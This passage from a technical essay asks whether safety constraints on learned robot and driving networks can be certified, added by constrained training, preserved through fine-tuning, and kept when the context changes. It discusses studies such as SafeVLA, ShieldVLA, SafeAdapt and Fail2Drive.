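The modified device should keep its intended use, so these plans suit changes of context much better than changes of mission. Retraining a network to read images from another scanner may fit within a plan, but using a lung-scan network to look for heart disease would not. A plan also covers only the changes its writers foresaw. The robot's engineers could have planned for new clothing or new roads, but they might not have thought of a forest.

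The US Defense Department instead checks systems after they change. Its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023, requires realistic testing before use. If a system's operating state later changes, for instance through machine learning, the system must go through testing and evaluation again to show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. This covers changes that nobody foresaw, but each change requires a new round of tests, and those tests are informative only if their conditions resemble those in which soldiers will use the system.

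The US Army's ordinary safety certification likewise covers equipment for an intended use and operating environment, as Mutuel explains in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the Army's aviation and missile safety office. Mutuel thinks the current safety requirements are probably unsuited to AI, and reports that the office has started to revise its software-safety regulation. Mutuel adds that technology and operational concepts now change faster than the Army can deliberately update its rules.

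Monitors can alert an operator when a system has left its approved domain, and statistical methods may let engineers reuse some old evidence after a change. Even with both, someone must first write down the domain.

### Models without a domain

Critics including Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, and Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, say that nobody can define a bounded domain for a general-purpose model. Its makers offer it for almost any task in almost any setting, so there is no specific use to certify it for.

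Engineers following the W-shaped process can't write requirements for a model that has no intended function. Without requirements and an ODD, they can't say what the test set should represent, so they can conclude little from a high score on it. Suppose the supply robot runs on a vision-language-action model and accepts any ten-word instruction from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. That allows $10^{30}$ instructions. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test, and each may call for different behaviour in the same place. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what their system should not be used for. The seller of a general-purpose model would find it hard to give a complete answer.

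Reviewers normally use traceability to find functions that nobody asked for. When a general-purpose model does only one job, nearly all its functions are of this kind.

One response is to certify each use of a network separately, even if the network was originally trained for broader purposes. The runway detector's engineers fine-tuned a network already trained for another purpose, then specified and tested it for landing approaches. The supply robot's owners could similarly restrict their model to 20 fixed commands and test each one on the road. Their approval would cover that version of the robot, using those commands on that road.

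Approving a fixed system for a bounded domain works, but the owners give up much of what they wanted from a general-purpose model, and they depend on its supplier. If 50 organisations have each certified a use and the supplier replaces the model every month, they would need 600 reassessments a year in total. They could keep the old version for as long as the supplier allows, but they would miss any corrections in newer versions.

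In September 2026, OpenAI proposed another approach, writing safety cases for the models themselves. Such a case could set limits on harms instead of uses. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't give substantial help with a particular kind of attack, or that its safeguards would block the attempt, whatever product the model is part of. This partly answers Khlaaf and Cummings, because a named harm gives reviewers something definite to examine.

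The developer's safety case for the model doesn't establish that the supply robot is safe. Whether the robot keeps to walking pace within two metres of a person depends on the model, but also on the robot's camera, its brakes and the ground, which the developer knows nothing about. The robot's owners could cite the developer's safety case as evidence about one component, but they would still have to write their own for the robot on its road, and another before they took it into the forest.

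## Can a safety constraint be added to a trained network and last?

Before the supply robot goes into the forest, its owners may want it to follow a rule that its training never covered, such as staying a metre away from rock faces. Stump thinks such constraints are hard to add to a trained network because nobody knows where its existing constraints came from. Those origins are obscure, but engineers have since trained simulated robots to respect new constraints without knowing them. The harder problem is keeping a constraint in force when the context changes or the network is trained again.

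### Three robots that avoid walls

Suppose three supply robots trained in the same walled yard, and each now keeps at least a metre from the walls. Robot A learned by trial and error, losing points whenever it came within a metre of anything solid. Robot B copied drivers who kept to the middle of the lane out of habit. Robot C copied drivers who were avoiding loose gravel along the foot of every wall. No test in the yard can distinguish the robots, because walls, lane edges and gravel always occur together there.

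The robots start to behave differently from one another when they leave. In a lane with smooth tarmac right up to a wall, robot A should still stay a metre from the wall. Robot B drives down the middle, however close that takes it to the wall, and robot C has nothing to keep it away. On a gravel forest track, robot C may not move.

How engineers can change a behaviour also depends on where it came from. If the owners want a gap of two metres, robot A's engineers can change the reward and retrain it, because they know which term produced the gap. The other two robots need new demonstrations, and engineers who guess the wrong cause may record the wrong ones. A real network probably combines several such influences, in proportions that nobody has measured.

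The same ambiguity exists between copies of a single network. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed. The copies scored almost equally on ordinary test images but differed much more on stress tests, such as pixelated images. Networks that diagnosed eye disease from retinal photographs also performed differently from one another on photographs from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data. The team called this underspecification, because the data and the test score don't determine which of many possible networks training will produce. The study is nearly six years old, but its reasoning applies to networks of any size. If ten copies of the supply robot's network brake equally well on roads, engineers can learn little from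 their road scores about which one to use in the forest.

Data attribution tries to work backwards from a behaviour to the recordings that produced it. The direct method is to remove a recording, retrain the network and see whether the robot's path changes, but nobody can afford to do this for a million recordings. Researchers estimate the result instead. Removing training example $z$ changes the output $f(x)$ by roughly

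$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z)$ is how strongly the example's loss responds to each weight, $\nabla f(x)$ is how strongly the output responds to each weight, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. Such estimates were long unreliable for deep networks. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reported nearly optimal estimates, obtained by calculating derivatives through the training run.

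Even a perfect estimate of each recording's influence wouldn't explain robot C's behavior. The most influential recordings would all show both gravel and drivers passing a wall at a distance. Attribution can identify which recordings mattered without identifying which feature the network learned from them.

Interpretability researchers look for that feature inside the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found patterns of internal activity in OpenVLA and π0 that correspond to ideas such as speed, and altered the robots' movements by strengthening those patterns. An engineer could look for a gravel pattern in robot C, suppress it and see whether the robot drifts towards the wall. If it did, that would be good evidence for one cause, though it wouldn't rule out others. Testing the robot in a simulated yard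 without gravel may be simpler, but an engineer would only think to do so if they already suspected the gravel.

### Training against a limit

Engineers who can't trace an old constraint can still train in a new one. In reinforcement learning, the robot earns a reward $r_t$ at each step for making progress. Engineers can add a separate cost $c_t$, often 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. They then look for the policy $\pi$, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward while its expected cost stays within a limit $d$:

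$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected reward and $J_c(\pi)$ the expected cost, the usual method of solution, called Lagrangian, puts a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \big[\, J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

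The training program alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price, with $\alpha$ setting the size of the adjustment:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The program raises the penalty while the robot exceeds the limit set by engineers and lowers it when the robot is under that limit. With a fixed penalty, engineers would have to guess a value large enough to discourage violations but not so large that the robot stops moving.

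But the limit applies to an average, so the best policy can include taking the riskier option some of the time. Suppose the robot can pass a walker quickly, for a reward of 10 and a 5% chance of coming too close, or slowly, for a reward of 8 and a 1% chance. With a limit of 2%, the best policy is to pass quickly a quarter of the time, because $0.25 \times 5\% + 0.75 \times 1\% = 2\%$. Passing slowly more often would reduce the reward. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes a separate safety layer for robot models, argues that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and that no explicit mechanism enforces the limits while the robot is running.

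An average also depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose a policy breaks its constraint in 1% of daytime runs and 10% of night runs, and 90% of its training runs are in daytime. Its overall rate is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1.9\%$, which meets a 2% limit. On a mission that is half night, the rate rises to 5.5%, nearly three times the limit, even though the weights are the same and the robot has trained in the dark before. The policy meets the limit only if at most a ninth of its runs are at night.

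The runway detector had the same problem with snow, but constrained training can help create the imbalance. Lowering the daytime rate by half a percentage point cuts the training average by 0.45 points, while the same improvement at night cuts it by only 0.05 points, so training is rewarded much more for improving the robot's behaviour by day. Engineers can set a separate limit for night runs, with its own penalty, so that the mix of day and night no longer matters, but they have to name each condition beforehand.

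### A household robot with a cost limit

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a vision-language-action model that controls a wheeled robot with an arm in simulated homes. The robot has to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The model had learned by imitation and had no explicit safety constraint. Zhang and colleagues defined five kinds of violation:

- getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner
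- hitting an obstacle that the robot has seen but that is now out of view
- damaging fragile things near the target
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

Each violation counts as 1. The training scenes came from a collection of 150,000 generated homes, in which such hazards are common. For comparison, the team used FLaRe, an existing method that trains for success alone. They set the limit at 20% of the violation count that FLaRe settled at, so the limit for finding an object was about 2.32 violations per run.

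| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

Across the three tasks, the total safety cost fell by 84% and success rose slightly. In the object-finding task, the cost usually fell below the limit within about the first million of 15 million training steps. Nobody had to work out where the original model's habits came from. This is good evidence that engineers can add a new constraint without first understanding the old ones, although nearly all of it comes from simulation.

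The result depended heavily on the training scenes. When the team used the same method in one-room homes without the special hazards, the cost of finding an object was 5.01 instead of 1.85, and success dropped to 64.5%. Engineers who want a constraint to hold in the forest would therefore need to train the robot in a simulated forest that includes situations where it might break that constraint.

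SafeVLA's safer behavior partly carried over to new situations. When the instructions used synonyms for the usual words, FLaRe's cost rose from 12.4 to 41.5, while SafeVLA's rose only from 1.85 to 2.51. SafeVLA's cost also stayed low when tasks were impossible to complete. It averaged 2.20 on these tasks, while FLaRe averaged 71.68 because it kept colliding with things as it tried.

Changing the rooms' appearance had more effect. New colours, lighting or materials, or all three together, raised the cost of finding an object to between 2.49 and 3.21. All four results exceed the team's limit of 2.32, so the constraint did not hold, even though the room layout and the task were the same. The robot was still much safer than FLaRe was in unchanged rooms, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety benefits are largely preserved.

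Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the robot had learned a general sense of safety. They had GPT-4 propose five new kinds of violation, such as hitting walls or getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA's cost on these was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. But 95% to 100% of the new violations also counted as violations under the original five definitions, so the test provides little evidence about a truly new constraint.

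An average can also hide how often violations occur. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) reran the published SafeVLA models with small errors in how far the robot moved at each step. On the combined task of finding and picking up an object, the safety-trained model succeeded in 55% of runs but did so without any violation in only 29%, so nearly half of its successful runs included at least one violation.

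Zhang and colleagues also ran the pick-up task on a physical robot with two arms. They report that it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they give no failure rates. To make the transfer work, they used separate pretrained models to convert camera images into object positions. This restores some of the modular structure that end-to-end systems leave out.

### Replacing the average with the worst moment

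Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, tried to avoid the trade-off between reward and cost. They start from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive when the state $s$ is safe and negative during a violation. Leaving out a discount factor, they define the value of a state as

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t)$$

$V$ is the worst margin that will occur if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on. For example, if a robot is too close to a person to brake or swerve in time, $V$ is already negative, even though the robot hasn't hit anyone yet. Simplex's recovery region uses the same idea, but engineers calculate that region from physics, whereas in ShieldVLA a second network, called a critic, learns to estimate $V$ from experience.

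The critic's safety estimate determines what training improves in each state. If the critic rates a state as safe, training improves only the task reward. In other states, training ignores the reward and moves the action towards higher estimated safety. Saving time can therefore no longer compensate for a violation in a state that the critic rates as unsafe.

Tayal and Nambi obtain the margin from camera images with a general vision-language model, which scores each training image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it. A simple statistical fit then converts the weighted total of these scores into a margin, using one label per run that records whether anything unsafe happened. Engineers can write a new constraint more easily this way, because they can add a question in ordinary language. However, what counts as unsafe then depends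 on another trained network, and Tayal and Nambi report that smaller models score rare scenes badly.

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA in five simulated settings and counted a run as successful only if it had no violations. ShieldVLA had a higher success rate and a lower safety cost, which is a measure of violations, in all five. For a small wheeled robot in a cluttered room, ShieldVLA succeeded in 54% of runs with a cost of 6.9, compared with 34% and 14.6 for SafeVLA. On the household fetching task, ShieldVLA succeeded in 49% of runs and SafeVLA in 34%. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the reductions in their main results table average about 47%.

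The costs under visual changes, as each team reports them for its own model, are as follows.

| Model and task | Usual scenes | New colours | New lighting | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA, finding an object | 1.85 | 3.10 | 2.49 | 3.21 |
| SafeVLA, fetching | 8.98 | 15.34 | 8.52 | 12.50 |
| ShieldVLA, household navigation | 1.44 | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| ShieldVLA, fetching | 5.50 | 6.20 | 6.33 | 7.18 |
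| ShieldVLA, small wheeled robot | 6.90 | 7.80 | 5.70 | 10.70 |

(Zhang and colleagues give SafeVLA's usual fetching cost as 8.08 in one table and 8.98 in another. Their combined changes include new materials, while ShieldVLA's don't.)

ShieldVLA held up better, and its safety cost fell in household navigation. Tayal and Nambi attribute this to the critic, which they say becomes more cautious when images look unfamiliar and so steers the robot into recovery sooner. That doesn't fit their design, because the finished robot runs without the critic, which is used only in training. Without a better explanation, the improvement is a weak reason to expect the same in a forest, which differs from the training scenes by much more than colour and lighting. They have not yet tested the method on physical robots.

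Learning a constraint by trial and error also means violating it during training. *SafeDojo* (2026) lists unsafe exploration and the need for large amounts of experience as weaknesses of the usual methods, and instead trains on costs that a video model predicts. The supply robot can't practise near-misses on real walkers, so its engineers would also need a simulator or a video model.

### Training the network again

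When constrained training ends, engineers copy only the network's weights to the robot. The cost signal and the multiplier $\lambda$ are part of the training program. If engineers later fine-tune the robot to imitate forest drives, the imitation loss includes neither of them. Fine-tuning may then change any weight if doing so helps the robot copy the drivers, including the weights that made it cautious.

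Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and customers then fine-tune them for their own purposes. This fine-tuning can weaken the safety training even when the new task is harmless. According to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that ordinary, widely used instruction datasets could have this effect. Other researchers have seen it in several families of models and in models adapted to medicine, finance and law. One likely reason is that safety training often changes mainly the first few words of a reply, so a fairly small change to the weights can undo it.

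Some remedies work well. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the problem as continual learning, which means learning new tasks without losing old abilities. It compared several methods on three language models that learned mathematics, sentiment classification or programming. A method called DER achieved the best balance of safety and usefulness. It stores examples of earlier behaviour and trains the model to reproduce its old outputs on them while it learns the new task. The supply robot's engineers could similarly mix stored encounters with people into the forest training. They wouldn't need to know which weights produce the robot's caution, but this would protect it only in situations like those they had stored.

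The equivalent test for robots would be to fine-tune a safety-trained model such as SafeVLA for a harmless new job and measure its violations again. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a vision-language-action model. SafeVLA provides some indirect evidence by reporting results for an imitation-trained model before and after FLaRe trained it for success alone. On the fetching task, success rose from 14% to 60.5%, while cost, the measure of safety violations, rose from 14.0 to 43.4. The same round of training can therefore make a robot much better at its job and much less safe, although this model had no trained-in constraint to lose and its cost fell on the other two tasks.

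The closest experiments use smaller networks. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated running robot to stay below 3.21 m/s, and removed or restored one of its legs every million steps. They did something similar with a many-legged robot, and had a robot arm learn a series of tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. Violations jumped when the task changed, even though the safety rule stayed the same. Existing methods generally failed to both enforce the safety rule and preserve skills from earlier tasks.

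Methods designed for safety were not necessarily better at remembering. In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), robots that trained with a standard safe-learning method forgot more than robots that trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a continual-learning method. EWC adds a penalty to the new loss for moving weights that mattered before:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

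Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the old value of a weight, $F_i$ estimates how much the old behaviour depends on it, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. In their experiments, Coursey and colleagues avoided the jump in violations with a version that also accounts for safety. But they told the learning program whenever the task changed and required safety only on average.

The EWC penalty can't guarantee that a constraint survives, because a strong enough reward on the new task can outweigh the penalty. Engineers often go further and freeze part of the network. Li and colleagues note that developers of vision-language-action models usually freeze the visual encoder, or change it only slightly, to preserve what it learned from internet images. This may help the robot keep recognising people, but the layers that control how it acts around them can still change.

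Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, replace the penalty with a hard boundary. They list every state in which some action would be unsafe, and use interval bounds, the method from formal verification, to find a range for each weight. Any network whose weights all lie within these ranges chooses a safe action in every listed state. During later training, the program moves any weight that leaves its range back to the edge:

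$$\theta_i^{*} - \alpha_i \;\le\; \theta_i \;\le\; \theta_i^{*} + \alpha_i$$

For example, in the two-ReLU network that engineers checked by hand, forest training could move the first weight anywhere between 2 and 2.2 without breaking the road speed limit, as long as the other weights stayed fixed.

In Anisimov and colleagues' experiments, the boundary preserved safety on the old task while the network learned a new one, whereas networks trained with EWC could become unsafe on the old task. This is the strongest form of lasting constraint so far, but the experiments used small grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The method needs a list of states and the unsafe actions in each, and nobody can write such a list for the images from a camera in a forest. Deeper networks also have looser bounds, which leave less room to learn. Like the proof for the small network, the guarantee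 covers only the old task.

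## How much is lost in contexts the network was not trained for?

When no guarantee covers a context, engineers have to estimate how much worse a network will perform there, and proponents of the data view and the architecture view expect different answers. If broad training keeps the loss in performance small, the supply robot mostly needs more recordings, but if the loss stays large or nobody can predict it, the robot needs parts that don't depend on the network's training data.

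### An upper limit on the loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on the error in a new context. It applies to yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a picture shows a person within 10 m. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error rate of a network $h$ on the road and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate in the forest. Leaving out a correction for finite samples,

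$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The term $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ measures how much the two places differ for networks of this type. Any two such networks disagree on some fraction of road pictures and some fraction of forest pictures, and $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ is the largest gap between those two fractions over all possible pairs of networks. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the road error and the forest error of $h^*$, the single network for which that sum is smallest.

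In the forest, the error rate of $h$ is at most that of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher than on roads. On roads, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their road error rates. Combining these inequalities proves the bound. If the robot's network is wrong on 1% of road pictures, $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is 10 percentage points, and $h^*$ is wrong on 1% of pictures in each place, the forest error is at most 13%.

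More road data can lower only $\varepsilon_S$. Engineers can estimate the gap between road and forest from unlabelled pictures by training a classifier to tell the two apart, but this doesn't reduce the gap. A deep network could probably learn to answer "yes" to nearly every forest picture and "no" to nearly every road picture. It would then disagree with a network that always answers "no" on almost every forest picture and almost no road pictures. The gap is then close to 1, so the bound doesn't rule out the person detector being wrong about every forest picture. The detector may still do well there, but this theory doesn't guarantee it.

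Labelled forest pictures help much more. Suppose training gives weight $\alpha$ to errors in the forest and $1-\alpha$ to errors on the road. The weighted error then differs from the true forest error by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda\right)$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0.9 reduces both troublesome terms to a tenth of their previous weight. But the result then depends mainly on the forest pictures, so chance matters more if there are only a few. This is a reasonable theoretical argument for fine-tuning.

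$\lambda$ depends on whether any one network could be right in both places, so more examples of the same kind don't reduce it. A network that sees only the junction can't be right about turning at a red light in both the United States and Germany without another input, such as the country. The right action also depends on the mission, since a robot delivering boxes should respond differently to a group of people ahead than one keeping them company. Roughly, a change of context increases $d$ and a change of mission increases $\lambda$.

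Engineers can't, in general, skip the labelling even if the new place looks much like the old one, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In one of their examples, the inputs are points on a line. The training inputs sit at the odd marks, where the right answer is always "no", and the new inputs sit at the even marks, where it is always "yes". The marks can be so close together that simple threshold rules barely distinguish the two sets, yet a learner that has seen only "no" will be wrong nearly every time. Even if some network would do well in both places, engineers still can't, in general, skip the labelling when the inputs differ too much.

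These are worst cases, and real forests are not designed to make a robot fail. But an engineer without labelled forest pictures is relying on an unchecked similarity between the forest and the training data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds much the same terms in later bounds, and none of those bounds removes the need to examine the new environment.

### Routes that differ in one thing

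A bound on single judgements is weak evidence about a whole drive, because each action changes what the camera records next. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured the loss over whole drives in CARLA, an open driving simulator. It introduced 200 short routes, averaging 219 m and arranged in 100 pairs, with 17 new classes of scenario. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and the same traffic, but one contains a familiar CARLA scenario (or an empty road) and the other contains a new one, so a difference in the results comes from that change.

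They tested seven learned driving models and a planner with hand-written rules.

| Model | Input | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
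| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based planner | True simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models lost 22.8% of their success rate on average, or about 15 percentage points, but the results varied widely with the kind of change. Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed this variation for the four strongest learned models, using a score that combines success with driving quality. The score fell by 7.2% when the models had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. It fell by 34% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when they needed a behaviour that was rare in their training.

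One of those behaviours is to stop and wait at a blocked road. In some tests the obstacle was a wall, usually printed with a full-size photograph of a road. All four models had near-perfect scores on the empty road and scored zero when the wall was there. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph and correctly identified a vehicle pictured on it. TransFuser++ also failed, even though it has a laser scanner, which a photograph can't fool.

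Another test closely resembles the supply robot's new mission. A small group of pedestrians walks along the lane, and the car should follow at a safe distance or overtake safely. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, with collisions in 87% of cases. Its text descriptions of its own actions often mentioned following a car or cyclist that wasn't there. Models that had learned to follow vehicles did not reliably do the same with people, and often drove too close and hit the pedestrians when the group paused.

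The rule-based planner's loss of 1.8% can't be compared fairly with the learned models' losses. The planner reads every object's true position from the simulator, so it never has to recognise anything. Gerstenecker and colleagues also extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, because they use it to check that each route is possible, while the benchmark forbids training a learned model on those scenarios. The result shows that engineers who know about a new situation can write rules that handle it, but not what the old rules would have done or how well the new ones would work with a real camera.

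Perception errors do not explain all of the loss. PlanT 2.0 also receives true object positions, but it learned to plan from examples, and it lost more than any model that had to detect objects itself. At roadworks, it scored 100 with the usual traffic cones and zero without them, although the large warning sign was still there and the model was given its exact position. In one blocked-road test, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across its path and still planned to drive at full speed. A better detector would not have helped, but a rule that braked in response to that detection would have stopped the car.

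### Seasons, night and other towns

The supply robot's move changes several conditions at once. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tried to separate such changes using VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from real recordings. They varied the surroundings, season, weather, time of day and other road users. A run counted as a success if the car completed 200 steps, a little under seven seconds, without leaving its lane or otherwise ending the run early.

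Moving from the countryside to the city reduced a network's performance by about 31% on average, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and rain reduced it by 7%. City and night together lowered performance by 29%, slightly less than either alone, possibly because street lighting helps, while a change from spring to summer combined with nightfall lowered it by 81%. An engineer therefore can't predict how a robot will perform in the forest at night by testing it in the forest by day and on the road by night, then adding the two losses.

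The choice of network mattered a great deal. Some networks took raw pixels as input, while others were small driving networks trained on features from general vision models, which had been pretrained on very large image collections.

| Driving network | Time per decision | Success, one change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, raw pixels | 7 ms | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
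| Transformer, raw pixels | 17 ms | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Transformer, DINO features | 40 ms | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| Transformer, CLIP features | 67 ms | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| Transformer, BLIP-2 features | 2,355 ms | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

Most of the times are approximate. With BLIP-2, the supply robot would travel nearly 12 m at 5 m/s before its first decision arrived, but CLIP achieves almost the same success in a usable time. Broad pretraining on other images removed most of the loss even though the driving examples were the same, which is the clearest evidence here for the data view.

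The tests are easy, though, because keeping to a lane for seven seconds requires the same behaviour in snow as in sunshine, and the network needs only to recognise the lane. Reaching a destination in an unfamiliar town takes more than that. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained three agents by reinforcement learning in one CARLA town, then tested them there on new routes and in four towns not used in training.

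| Agent | Success, training town | Success, average of four new towns | Average collision speed, new towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 14.3% | 10.8 km/h |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 6.8% | 11.0 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 5.8% | 4.9 km/h |

The agent that performed best in its training town was the worst in the new towns, by a small margin. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of changing towns. In the town with motorways, the agents covered two to four times as much distance as in the training town and still rarely reached the destination, which suggests that the routes there were longer. DriveVLM-RL kept one advantage: its collisions were the slowest in every new town. It had learned partly from a vision-language model's judgements of danger, and some of that caution seems to have carried over to the new towns, although its ability to reach the destination did not.

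### Driving models trained on real roads

Advocates of more data can fairly object that a network trained in one simulated town was bound to struggle in another. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined six published driving models, five of which were trained on real driving data. These five included NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained partly on data from the company's own fleet.

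Researchers edited a real photograph to see whether the models' planned paths would change. In one version they erased a pedestrian, and in another they darkened the scene to resemble night. For every model, erasing the pedestrian shifted the planned path less than half as far as darkening the scene did. In the darkened scene, three models planned to drive faster, one of them by 37%, and to pass closer to the pedestrian.

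Yang and colleagues tested a change of place by writing down seven predictions from 88 frames recorded in Boston before they looked at the results for 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Four predictions held. The models kept roughly the same order in how far ahead they planned to drive and how steady their plans were when the pedestrian didn't matter, and the same model collided most. But only 60% of the numerical readings stayed within the range estimated in Boston, short of the 70% the researchers had required. Engineers could use such a test to choose between two models for a new city, but not to carry over the failure rate needed for a safety constraint with a stated limit.

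In the study's most alarming result, seeing a pedestrian produced a genuine avoiding movement in only 15 of 787 cases (1.9%) where the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of them. Unfamiliar scenes don't explain this, because the scenes resembled the training data for five of the six models. The result also doesn't mean that the models would hit 98% of pedestrians, since each plan covers only 2.5 seconds, many cases use an artificially raised speed, and a moving car would keep planning as it drew nearer. But if a model barely responds to pedestrians in familiar scenes, its response can't get much weaker in new ones, so a benchmark that compares old and new contexts could record no loss at all.

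Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA, the two models with the broadest training on real driving, hardly changed speed when the scene went dark. That fits the data view, although both had also trained on material from the collection that supplied the test frames. They scored 0.01 and 0.02 on a test of whether seeing a pedestrian made the plan safer, scored from −1 to 1, while the human drivers' actual paths scored 0.57. The extra data may have made the models steadier, but it had not produced the response to a person that the supply robot needs most.

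### What more data has changed so far

Mallak and Maalouf found that adding more recordings of the same kind helps slightly. Going from five recordings of summer countryside to fourteen raised average success in changed conditions from 52.4% to 57.2%. Their headline gain of 11.8 points compares five spring recordings with fourteen summer ones, so it mixes the effects of quantity and season. A single autumn recording did better than five from spring, at 51.5% against 45.4%, so the choice of conditions to record can apparently matter as much as the amount recorded.

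Adding different conditions to the training data had a larger effect where the network was weak. These tests used the BLIP-2 features and began with a network trained on the countryside by day. Adding night drives in the countryside raised success in the city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, even though none of the new recordings showed a city. Adding dry city driving as well raised success in the city in rain from 78.7% to 93.1%. Success in the countryside by day fell by less than two percentage points. But on country roads at night with animals, success fell from 86.2% before the network was trained on any night drives to 80.8% afterwards.

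Training in varied homes also made SafeVLA's household robot safer, but the robot still exceeded its safety limit when the colours and lighting changed.

Pretraining on images and text helps with some changes more than others. SimLingo is built on a vision-language model and lost 30.6% of its success in *Fail2Drive*, more than the other models that drive from sensors. Orion also contains a language model and lost the least, but it had succeeded on only about half the familiar routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that such pretraining isn't necessarily enough. This doesn't conflict with the large gains in VISTA, where the correct action stayed the same while the picture changed, and pretraining helped the network act correctly despite the change. A photograph of a road printed on a wall demands a different action, and having learned what roads look like made SimLingo's mistake more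 likely.

Wayve reports that safety and smoothness carried over to new countries better than the handling of road signs and local rules, roughly as the bound would suggest. Streets in different countries look different but mostly require the same driving, so varied data can prepare a system for them, whereas a sign or a rule can change the correct action in a similar scene. But Wayve's figures don't isolate one change at a time as the paired routes do, and they don't show how its system would respond to a printed wall.

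Networks with broad pretraining keep most of their performance when new weather, seasons or light change how a scene looks, and data from one place can improve driving in another. The evidence for unfamiliar cities is promising but comes mainly from the companies selling the systems. None of these studies shows that more data of the usual kind closes the gap when a situation calls for an action the network has rarely seen. Demonstrations of that action probably would, since the stronger models handle most of the scenarios they were trained on, but someone would first have to identify which action is missing from the data.

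This changes which data is worth recording for the supply robot. A few days of driving behind people who stop without warning, step backwards or sit down in the path would be more useful than another thousand hours of empty forest track, even if the engineers recorded those days in a car park. The forest footage would teach the robot what trees look like, which a pretrained vision model can largely recognise already.

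## Do monitors and safety filters still work when the context changes?

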